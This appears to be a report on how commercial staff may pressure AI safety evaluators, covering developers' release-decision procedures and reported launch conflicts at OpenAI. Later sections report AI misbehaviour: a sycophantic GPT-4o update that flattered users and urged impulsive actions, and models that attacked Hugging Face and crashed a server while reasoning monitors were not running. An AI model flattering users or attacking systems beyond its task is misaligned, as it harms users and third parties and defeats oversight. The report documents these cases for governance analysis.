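# How AI developers' executives and product teams may argue their case to safety evaluators

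## What is internal advocacy, and when does it become pressure?

Before release, companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or breaking into computer networks. Safety evaluators, who may be on the developer's staff or come from outside, run these tests and judge both the model's dangers and the safeguards around it. Their results can delay or stop a launch. Executives, product managers and sales staff (commercial staff, for short) have reasons to talk to evaluators, because their goals, and often their pay, depend on the launch going ahead. Evaluators have some reason to listen, because commercial staff know things about the product that evaluators may not. It is hard to tell a useful conversation from one that distorts the result.

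### An invented release

An imaginary AI developer is a week from launching a model. Ruth leads the product and Anton leads the evaluation. The company has a published safety framework that sets out which dangers it tests for and what conditions a model must meet before release. One condition is that, with its safeguards on, the model may complete no more than 10 per cent of 40 simulated cyberattacks. Anton's team runs the test and the model completes seven, or 17.5 per cent.

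Ruth reads the logs that evening. In three of the seven successes, whoever built the simulated network had left an administrator's password in an open file, and the model simply used it. She writes to Anton that this is not hacking and that the model has not really failed.

She may have a point, but the result depends on how Anton treats the three tasks. If he counts them as failed break-ins, the model has completed 4 of 40, exactly 10 per cent, and passes. If he excludes them as broken, it has completed 4 of 37, or 10.8 per cent, and fails. He could also reply that real networks have passwords in open files, and leave the count at seven.

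Whatever he chooses goes into the finding, his statement of what the tests show about the model. At this company, the chief risk officer then writes a recommendation, which is advice based on the findings to release, delay, restrict or withhold the model. The chief executive makes the release decision, which is binding. Real developers divide these roles differently. If the company strengthens its safeguards in the meantime, Anton's team tests again, because the question is always about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

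These steps roughly follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories identify a model's risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the process. The Commission notes that the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, but the chapter has had wider influence. The evaluation organisation METR drew mainly on it when writing its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer.

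### What someone offers, and by what route

Internal advocacy is an attempt by commercial staff to persuade safety evaluators with evidence or argument. Ruth's message about the passwords is an example. She wants her launch, but her motive does not make her point any stronger or weaker.

Pressure is an attempt to influence an evaluator with something other than evidence or argument, such as a threat, a reward or an imposed deadline.

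A developer may prescribe a formal channel for advocacy, with rules on who may speak, when, and what goes on record. Off-channel contact is any attempt to influence an evaluation outside that channel, whether or not it amounts to pressure. If a developer has prescribed no channel, no contact counts as off-channel, but evaluators can still face plenty of pressure.

Arguing off-channel is different from making a threat, but people easily confuse the two because threats tend to happen in private. If Ruth catches Anton in the lift and explains about the passwords, her argument is honest even though it is off-channel. A vice-president who remarks in a minuted meeting that teams which block launches will have smaller budgets next year is making a threat through the proper channel.

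The conversation in the lift and the vice-president's threat do different damage. When Ruth makes her claim to Anton in the lift, a colleague who could have corrected her doesn't hear it, and if Anton revises his finding, nobody else can tell why. A contact log addresses both problems fairly well by recording each attempt to influence an evaluation, with its sender, content, time and the evaluator's answer. It helps much less with the vice-president's threat, because it preserves evidence that may matter later but doesn't stop Anton from hearing the threat.

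The definition of pressure does not quite cover some kinds of influence. If the chief executive tells Anton, politely and with reasons, that the method looks wrong, she has offered only an argument, but Anton may give way because she sets his salary. For auditors, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) separates independence of mind, meaning judgement free of compromising influences, from independence in appearance, meaning the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt that judgement. Independence in appearance depends on the circumstances, so nobody has to prove what the chief executive intended. An AI developer therefore has a reason to care about who makes an argument as well as what the argument is.

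### Six requests

Ruth could ask Anton for a number of things in the week she has left. The table sorts six of them.

| Request | What Ruth might write | How it sorts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying missing data | "Your team never had these network logs." | Advocacy |
| Disputing a method | "Using an exposed password is not a break-in." | Advocacy |
| Asking for a re-test | "Repair the three tasks and run the set again." | Advocacy if she gives a reason; pressure if she just keeps demanding another run |
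| Narrowing the scope | "The launch version has no network access, so leave break-ins out." | Advocacy as an argument; pressure as an order |
| Fixing the deadline | "We need your finding by Friday, finished or not." | Pressure |
| Hinting at a career | "People will remember who held this up." | Pressure |

Supplying data is clearly legitimate advocacy if Ruth hands over all of it and not just the logs that help her. The career hint is clearly pressure, because it gives Anton no information about the model. GAO's examples of undue influence include interference over an auditor's pay and promotion, and influences that put the auditor's job at risk for reasons other than incompetence or misconduct. A hint is hard to prove, though, because Ruth can always say that she meant nothing by it.

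The four requests in between are hard because each has a legitimate form that looks, on paper, almost the same as the illegitimate one.

**Disputing a method.** Ruth looked at the seven successes but not the 33 failures, some of which may also have had faults, such as a crashed tool or a task that no one could have completed. Correct objections can still skew the result if people look for errors on only one side. An appendix to the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, addresses the opposite error. Under it, evaluation teams should have enough engineering support to find and fix bugs or model refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The sensible response to Ruth is to accept her complaint and then check all 40 tasks for faults in both directions.

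**Asking for a re-test.** Repeating a test is good practice. The European Commission lists re-running evaluations several times under different conditions as one way to show that results are accurate. Re-testing becomes a problem when it happens only after a failure.

Suppose the model's true success rate is 15 per cent per task, well over the 10 per cent limit, and the tasks are independent. It will still complete four or fewer of the 40 tasks, and so pass, by luck about 26 per cent of the time. If Ruth can ask for up to three runs and keep the best, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.74³, or about 60 per cent. A model that ought to fail now passes more often than not, though no one has lied or threatened anybody. If Anton instead fixes three runs in advance and pools all 120 tasks against the same limit, the chance of a false pass falls to about 7.5 per cent, even though the maximum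 number of runs is the same.

**Narrowing the scope.** Ruth might be right that the launch version cannot reach a network. Testing should reflect how people will use the product, and in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, signatories commit to matching the expected use context. But they also commit to matching the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and those people may connect it to a network themselves. GAO counts outside influence on scope as a threat when it could "improperly limit or modify" the work, but deciding what is improper takes judgement.

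Requests to change an evaluation's scope deserve more suspicion than requests to change its method, partly because a narrowed scope is hard to notice. Every sentence in the final finding can be true even though a test that could have revealed a danger is missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment, lists narrowed scope and premature sign-off as the two aims of internal pressure on safety teams. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further and claims that developers scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch. That claim is an argument from incentives and is probably too sweeping to describe every test, though launch plans and safety testing do conflict at real companies. Stating in the finding what Anton's team left out, and at whose request, is a partial remedy that takes almost no effort.

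**Fixing the deadline.** Someone has to choose a launch date, and telling Anton when the chief executive will meet to decide is just information. He can then report what he has and hasn't finished by that day. It becomes pressure when Ruth insists on a complete finding by a date that doesn't allow for complete tests. As a rough guide, the Future of Life Institute copy of the Code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, including time to design, debug, run and analyse the evaluation. Ruth's week allows five, which may well be enough to re-test three repaired tasks but is almost certainly too short for a new evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) raises the same worry about outside evaluators, whose findings may be weaker when time and information are short.

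### Independence for a finding, a recommendation and a decision

Suppose the launch is worth 50 million dollars to the company. The chief executive may properly weigh that sum when deciding whether to delay for three months or launch next week with the network tools removed. The evaluators should leave commercial benefit out of their finding, because it doesn't affect how many of the 40 break-ins the model completed.

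Regulators of other hazards have long separated assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. Kreeger, in *Assessing the Terms of Risk*, quotes definitions from a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Risk assessment characterises the possible harm, and risk management then weighs the options for action, including engineering, social and economic considerations. EU food law makes the same distinction. Under *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), assessors work independently, objectively and transparently from the available scientific evidence, while managers consider the assessment along with other legitimate factors. The text on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex (2021) defines risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment".

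Independence therefore has to mean something different at each step.

For a finding, it means that only evidence and argument about the model may change the text. This rules out influence from Anton's own interests as well as Ruth's. If he holds shares that will rise sharply on launch day, he has a motive to favor the launch even if nobody pressures him. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out minimum terms for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The assessors must keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on the outcome. The reason for banning outcome-dependent pay applies equally to evaluators the developer employs.

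When someone makes a recommendation, independence mostly means being free to give unwelcome advice. The chief risk officer can acknowledge that the launch has value, and if two restrictions would reduce the danger equally, she can sensibly recommend the cheaper one. But she should not decide that 17.5 per cent is close enough to 10 because of the 50 million dollars. A developer can satisfy the relevant measure in the European Commission's Code by giving the job of supporting and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments, to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

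The release decision naturally depends partly on business interests, because the chief executive answers for the company's income as well as its risks. She needs a limit on how far income can influence the decision. Signatories to the Code proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and they must describe in a report to the regulator how they reached the decision. She can therefore use the launch's value to choose among options that meet the limit, but not to justify releasing a model that breaks it.

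The 10 per cent limit reflects someone's judgement about how much risk is worth running. Ruth may think it too strict, and she may be right, but Anton is the wrong person to hear that argument. The people who own the safety framework can change the limit openly, for every later model, whereas Anton could only skew his finding to fit a policy the company has not adopted.

No one can keep fact and judgement wholly apart, either. Anton exercises judgement whenever he decides what counts as a break-in. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) supplemented the 1983 scheme with an approach that was "less linear and more interactive". The 1983 report's practical advice is still useful for a developer. It recommended that agencies publish written assessments before making regulatory decisions and have outside scientists review those assessments, as the National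 Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) recounts. If Anton's finding is in writing before the chief executive's meeting starts, everyone can at least see which document the commercial arguments changed.

### Concerns that run the other way

Internal advocacy is easy to confuse with an employee's warning that a model is dangerous, because both involve staff, evaluators and internal channels. An engineer who tells the board or a regulator that she thinks Anton's test missed something is also trying to affect a release. But she usually has less power than the people she is warning, and she needs protection, whereas the listener needs it when Ruth or the vice-president argues for a launch.

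Advocacy and safety concerns therefore need different rules. Advocacy is best recorded in full, with names, because the risk is hidden influence. Safety concerns may need anonymity, since a log with names could deter people from raising them. The European Commission's signs of a healthy risk culture include staff feeling comfortable raising concerns and the company not retaliating against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true. If a developer sent safety concerns through the channel it built for product managers, it would expose the people who raised them.

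If Anton receives the message about who held up the launch and reports it, he becomes an employee raising a concern as well as the evaluator whom others want to persuade. He needs a way to report it that does not go through Ruth or the vice-president.

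## Who makes the release decision at the large developers?

At OpenAI the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the release decision. Evaluators report, a safety group advises, and the board can overrule the decision. The other large developers' published policies also leave the decision to senior people inside the company, but differ in how many people share it, who outside management can see it, and how much is put in writing.

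### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

The main text is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

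The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of company leaders from different functions, sits between the evaluators and the chief executive. A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. For each test OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, along with any observations that should affect how the group reads them.
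3. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it can't tell, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or an outside evaluation.
4. Staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk, and any notable limits to the information.
5. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a different kind of release.
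6. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
7. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it or order a different course.

Ruth, the product lead in the invented release, could argue her case at step 2. Her complaint about the exposed passwords is the sort of observation that should affect how the SAG interprets a score. It could matter more at OpenAI than at her own company, because the test score alone does not determine the decision there. OpenAI describes the decision about a threshold as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how robust the test methods were. That is sensible, since tests have faults, but it leaves more room for persuasion than a fixed limit of 10 per cent. The framework doesn't specify who writes the observations or whether a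 product manager may contribute one.

Ruth could also argue that a competitor has already launched. When the SAG judges safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders can partly check whether OpenAI has met these conditions.

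### The Safety Advisory Group's independence

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate.

OpenAI justifies these terms by saying that reappointment keeps experience in the group and turnover brings in fresh views. But the chief executive both receives the advice and chooses the advisers. A member who argues against a launch may not be in the group a year later, and nobody would have to dismiss her or explain why. A member could have this in mind even if the chief executive intends none of it.

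The framework does not cover members' pay or their removal before the year is up. The members are OpenAI leaders, so the company presumably pays them, and their other work may depend on the launch. The framework also does not reserve places for people without commercial duties. A "cross-functional" group could well include a product executive, in which case some of the internal advocacy would happen inside the group that is supposed to weigh it.

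The SAG also cannot stop a launch by withholding its view. Leadership can decide without its participation, and OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A fair argument for this is that a group able to stall forever would have a veto without having to answer for the consequences. But OpenAI could have dealt with stalling by setting a deadline for the group's advice, whereas the provision as written lets leadership go ahead without any.

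OpenAI also asks the SAG to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This is risky when the evidence is uncertain, because a member who wants three more weeks of testing has to justify the disruption as well as the testing.

The written record is reasonably good until the SAG gives its advice. OpenAI commits to documenting the relevant reports to the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing, though it may redact them. The framework does not explicitly require a record of why leadership rejected a recommendation, though the published reasons might cover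 this.

### What the board's committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee matters because, unlike the SAG, it is not appointed by leadership. Under the 2025 framework, the committee sees how the process works, can review decisions, and can demand reports and information from leadership, while the full board has the power to reverse decisions. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, and legal agreements now support the committee's powers.

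These powers let the committee step in, but Step 7 does not require it to approve a release beforehand, so its ability to intervene depends heavily on whether its members hear about a disagreement in time. Appendix B of the framework, which lays out the decision procedure, gives a SAG member who loses an argument no set route to the committee. Like any employee, she can use OpenAI's policy for raising concerns if she thinks the company has broken the framework, but a launch she considers unwise may not break it.

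### Has OpenAI replaced the 2025 text?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One was an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that builds on the current framework.

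The announcement did not change the release procedure, but it described who stops a dangerous training run or test. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, which has no equivalent for releases, staff well below the chief executive are supposed to act first.

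OpenAI does not seem to have published a new framework by mid-November. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The post still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, even though OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. That statement was not a commitment, and the September post has its own section on the safeguards that Critical abilities require. Still, OpenAI reached its highest level of danger under a decision procedure written before it had a model that dangerous.

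On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews that a model must pass to move from one stage to the next. The SAG "may" review the resulting determinations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. By contrast, the 2025 framework makes reviewing the reports for each covered release part of the SAG's job. The word "may" in a blog post is weak evidence that OpenAI has loosened this rule, and the framework's Appendix B remains the fullest public account of who decides.

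### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators and published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). The company said the document shows how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice, and that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The new framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident.

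The new document refers readers back to Appendix B for the release decision. It adds that OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the residual risk is above acceptable levels. OpenAI also records why it considers the risks acceptable, informed by the SAG and, where available, outside experts, and notes the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Anyone who later asks whether a commercial argument distorted the judgement could check this record.

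Under the document, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, for instance to help the SAG, but doesn't commit to doing so for every release. Two subsidiaries are responsible for compliance: OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes, but the document doesn't specify what happens if they disagree with the chief executive about a launch.

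Under the section on changes, executive leadership may propose updates, so an executive who finds a limit too strict can raise it there instead of with the evaluators. The SAG, the general counsel and the heads of several safety, security and compliance functions may also propose updates. The legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI undertakes to publish them, with its justification, within 30 days. The process is slow for anyone trying to save an imminent launch, which is probably an advantage.

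### The 2026 reorganisation

While these texts stayed largely the same, OpenAI changed the leadership of its safety teams. In July 2026 WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation that brought the safety and research teams together. According to a staff memo that WIRED saw, the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the former vice-president of research and head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

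Mark Chen, the chief research officer, justified the change in the memo by saying that the demands on safety kept growing because OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened greatly. The argument has some force, since evaluators who work alongside researchers learn about a new model sooner and can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. But evaluators also most need someone senior who isn't in charge of the schedule when releases are faster. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead.

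A vice-president of research and safety is not the separate risk executive that the EU's Code of Practice describes. OpenAI may have given that role to someone else. Its Frontier Governance Framework mentions a chief compliance officer, for example, but does not describe the job.

A second change is in dispute. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, divided by subject, and the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

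An OpenAI spokesperson told both Constantin's outlet and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain, whom the company now called head of safety. Constantin added that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, and that her own outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

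The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In both, separate leaders handle separate dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those leaders still make up a team. How the leaders are organized matters more for commercial pressure than whether they are called a team. A product manager who wants a milder interpretation of a cyber test result has one subject lead to convince, and that lead may have fewer colleagues close enough to the work to object. But if the leads all report to Jain, she can compare what each of them hears, and the SAG still reviews the whole case on paper.

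The subject leads reportedly answer to Jain, who answers to Glaese. This puts OpenAI's evaluators outside sales and product, but under someone who is also responsible for research, whose success depends partly on models reaching the public.

### Anthropic

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, gave a safety officer a share of the decision. Staff reported on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability and whether the safeguards were adequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with making the policy work, then made the final determination. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so its terms are weaker evidence of how the company would decide a launch today.

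An officer who must agree to a release has more power than a group that only advises, but the choice of officer matters. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to intimidate and hard for a chief executive to ignore. But Kaplan also owns part of the company, and he helps lead the research he is judging, so he is responsible for both progress and restraint, as with Glaese's post at OpenAI.

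If the two decided to go ahead, they first had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the underlying report and any feedback on it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose some of the company's directors. The policy gave the trust no veto over a release. Its influence came from the directors it chose, and that influence is limited because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Still, the rule let people with no financial stake in the release see the record while there was time to object.

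### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, staff must make a written case that releasing it would be safe. The appropriate governance body must find that case adequate before general release. This is closer to a required approval than the SAG's role is. The company has named several such bodies, including its Responsibility and Safety Council, which its chief operating officer has co-chaired with a vice-president for responsibility. The framework does not specify who appoints and removes committee members, so an outsider cannot tell how freely they could refuse approval.

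Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 went furthest in involving the commercial side. Research or product teams reviewed the assessment of residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines joining as needed. A leadership team then approved the release, asked for more testing or required more safeguards. A product manager could be one of the reviewers, so she had no need to lobby them. Her role was at least open, but if her view and the evaluators' went into the same document, a reader might struggle to separate them.

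xAI published less about who decides. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provided for named owners of particular risks and let employees report concerns anonymously. That identifies someone to blame if a safeguard fails, but it doesn't tell an evaluator whether a risk owner can hold up a launch.

The policies at all of these companies leave in-house evaluators' pay, promotion and dismissal to ordinary management. Under these policies, an evaluator whose finding delays a product usually has no more protection than any other employee who has displeased a manager.

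### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria based on how other safety-critical industries manage risk. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

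The governance criteria include people with the standing to challenge management's decisions about risk, a board committee that oversees risk, and an internal audit function independent of the executives it checks. OpenAI clearly has the board committee. The SAG provides some challenge, though leadership picks its members. Internal audit is less evident in OpenAI's two frameworks, which provide for audits of security controls and a yearly assessment of the Frontier Governance Framework but do not set up independent auditors to check after a release whether the company followed its own procedure.

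The totals measure what companies have published, so a careful developer with a short document may score lower than a careless one with a long document. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. They are still useful for judging pressure on evaluators, because outsiders can hold a company only to the rules it has made public.

### Contact between commercial staff and evaluators

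Neither of OpenAI's frameworks specifies which commercial staff may approach an evaluator or a SAG member about a pending release, when they may do so, or whether anyone must make a note of it. The closest provisions are one that gives employees access to a summary of the test results and a policy on raising concerns. A product manager might find something in the summary she wants to dispute, but the provision doesn't set out how to do so. The policy is for people who think OpenAI has broken its rules, so it doesn't cover a product manager who wants a faster answer.

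The 2025 policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to contain a contact rule either. Any of these companies may have one in an internal handbook, and a private rule could work well. But judging by the published texts, no developer has prescribed a formal channel for internal advocacy. Ruth could write to Anton, telephone the chair of the safety group and speak to the chief executive after a meeting without bypassing any published channel. At OpenAI, her argument would enter the record only if someone put it in a report or the SAG mentioned it in its reasons.

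## What happened when launch plans and safety evaluation conflicted?

Developers have not published contact rules or logs, so the public learns about conflicts over launches from leaks, court testimony and the companies' own statements. Nearly all the known cases come from OpenAI. In some cases the company put the launch date first, or staff say it did, while in others OpenAI held a model back. None of the accounts describes an executive asking an evaluator to change a finding. People disagreed about whether a model needed a review, how long the tests could take, how closely staff should watch the model during them, and how much the results should count.

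### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need the board's review. The court saw her video deposition in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

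Murati said she had checked Altman's claim about legal advice with Jason Kwon, who joined the company as its general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing". So, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the board's review.

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from March 2025. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the investigation and adds that the head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. The summary also mentions a decision not to use the board, but Murati testified under oath that the model went through it, and her account is the better evidence.

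In thezvi's view, leaving this model out of the review was "not crazy" in itself, but the alleged misstatement of the lawyer's opinion was serious. That seems right. If an executive argues that a model is too similar to the last one to need a review, others can test the argument by examining the model. If he says the lawyers have already settled the question, others can check only by asking the lawyers, which most people wouldn't do.

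The evidence that Altman's version differed from Kwon's is fairly strong, but the evidence about why is weaker, because Altman could have misunderstood a lawyer. Two public responses from OpenAI and Altman don't address what he told Murati. OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of his company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When The Verge asked Altman why OpenAI's board had lost trust in him before it briefly dismissed him in 2023, he said that was a better question for the board.

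According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the *Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The excerpt also claims that Altman failed to tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India without the joint board's approval. According to Courthouse News, McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the directors had not been confident they were well enough informed to make decisions.

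Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, told the court about a model that was released before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low. OpenAI's lawyers then got her to agree that, in her speculative opinion, its approach to safety was better than xAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the model was released before the review.

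### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush their tests for catastrophic harm to meet the launch date. According to Futurism's summary of the report, the tests took one week, and employees protested. One anonymous source said that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and had basically failed at the process.

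A second anonymous source, from OpenAI's preparedness team, agreed that the company had squeezed the testing schedule but said there was enough time to complete the tests because staff had done dry runs beforehand. This person did not think the team had skirted the tests, but said the team had told itself afterwards not to do it that way again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees.

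These accounts are compatible, because the team could have finished every planned test in a week and still have had too little time to act on a bad result. The second source is probably more useful, because someone defending the team's work had no obvious reason to exaggerate the time pressure. Neither source claims that anyone hid or changed a result.

The pressure came through the schedule, so executives may never have sent evaluators a message that a contact log could have recorded. A week is much shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, but OpenAI broke no rule because that figure did not exist yet. The dry runs probably account for part of the difference.

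But dry runs can't reveal a danger that first appears in the final version of a model. A week may be enough if every test comes back clean, but if one result is alarming, the evaluators need to repeat the test, bring in experts and try out safeguards. To do any of that, they have to ask for a delay after the company has already announced the launch date or at least made plans around it.

### An update that users liked and testers doubted

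In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened before the launch.

OpenAI put an update to ChatGPT through several checks. Staff ran automated tests of its ability and personality, along with safety tests that could block a launch. Experienced model designers spent time talking to it in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

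This update did well in the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions, and it chose to launch. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

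OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a blogger who read the company's account closely, thought its biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgment.

OpenAI's A/B tests were especially poorly suited to catching this fault. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests used the same kind of rating as one of their measures. So the company trained the model partly to win users' approval, then took that approval as a sign that the model was ready. OpenAI concedes that the tests lacked the right signals, but it doesn't spell out this circularity.

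In OpenAI's account, nobody pressured the testers. The people deciding heard their view but gave more weight to the numbers, which also had commercial value because people tend to keep using a product they like. The account is credible because OpenAI was admitting a mistake, but the company didn't say who made the decision or whether product staff argued for the launch.

OpenAI's rules also left the testers in a weak position. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so concerns about the model's personality were not formal grounds for stopping one. The company promised to start treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good.

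### The emails about monitoring

In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the report, which DT Next republished, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

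If the report is accurate, this is the clearest known example of a release date affecting how OpenAI ran its tests. The employees raised a safety concern. In their reported reply, the executives cited a deadline and did not dispute the concern, for instance by arguing that the existing monitoring was good enough.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was committed to safety, took reports and concerns seriously, and had internal channels for safety issues. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. He does not appear to have disputed that the emails exist.

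The *Times* saw messages, so its evidence is better than recollection alone. But it paraphrases the executives' reply without naming the sender, and both employees are anonymous. The newspaper also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright; OpenAI denies the claims.

Later events suggest that the employees had a point. A September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, draws on the company's documents about the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. On 27 June its responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations three days later, after a patch, and the attack took place that month.

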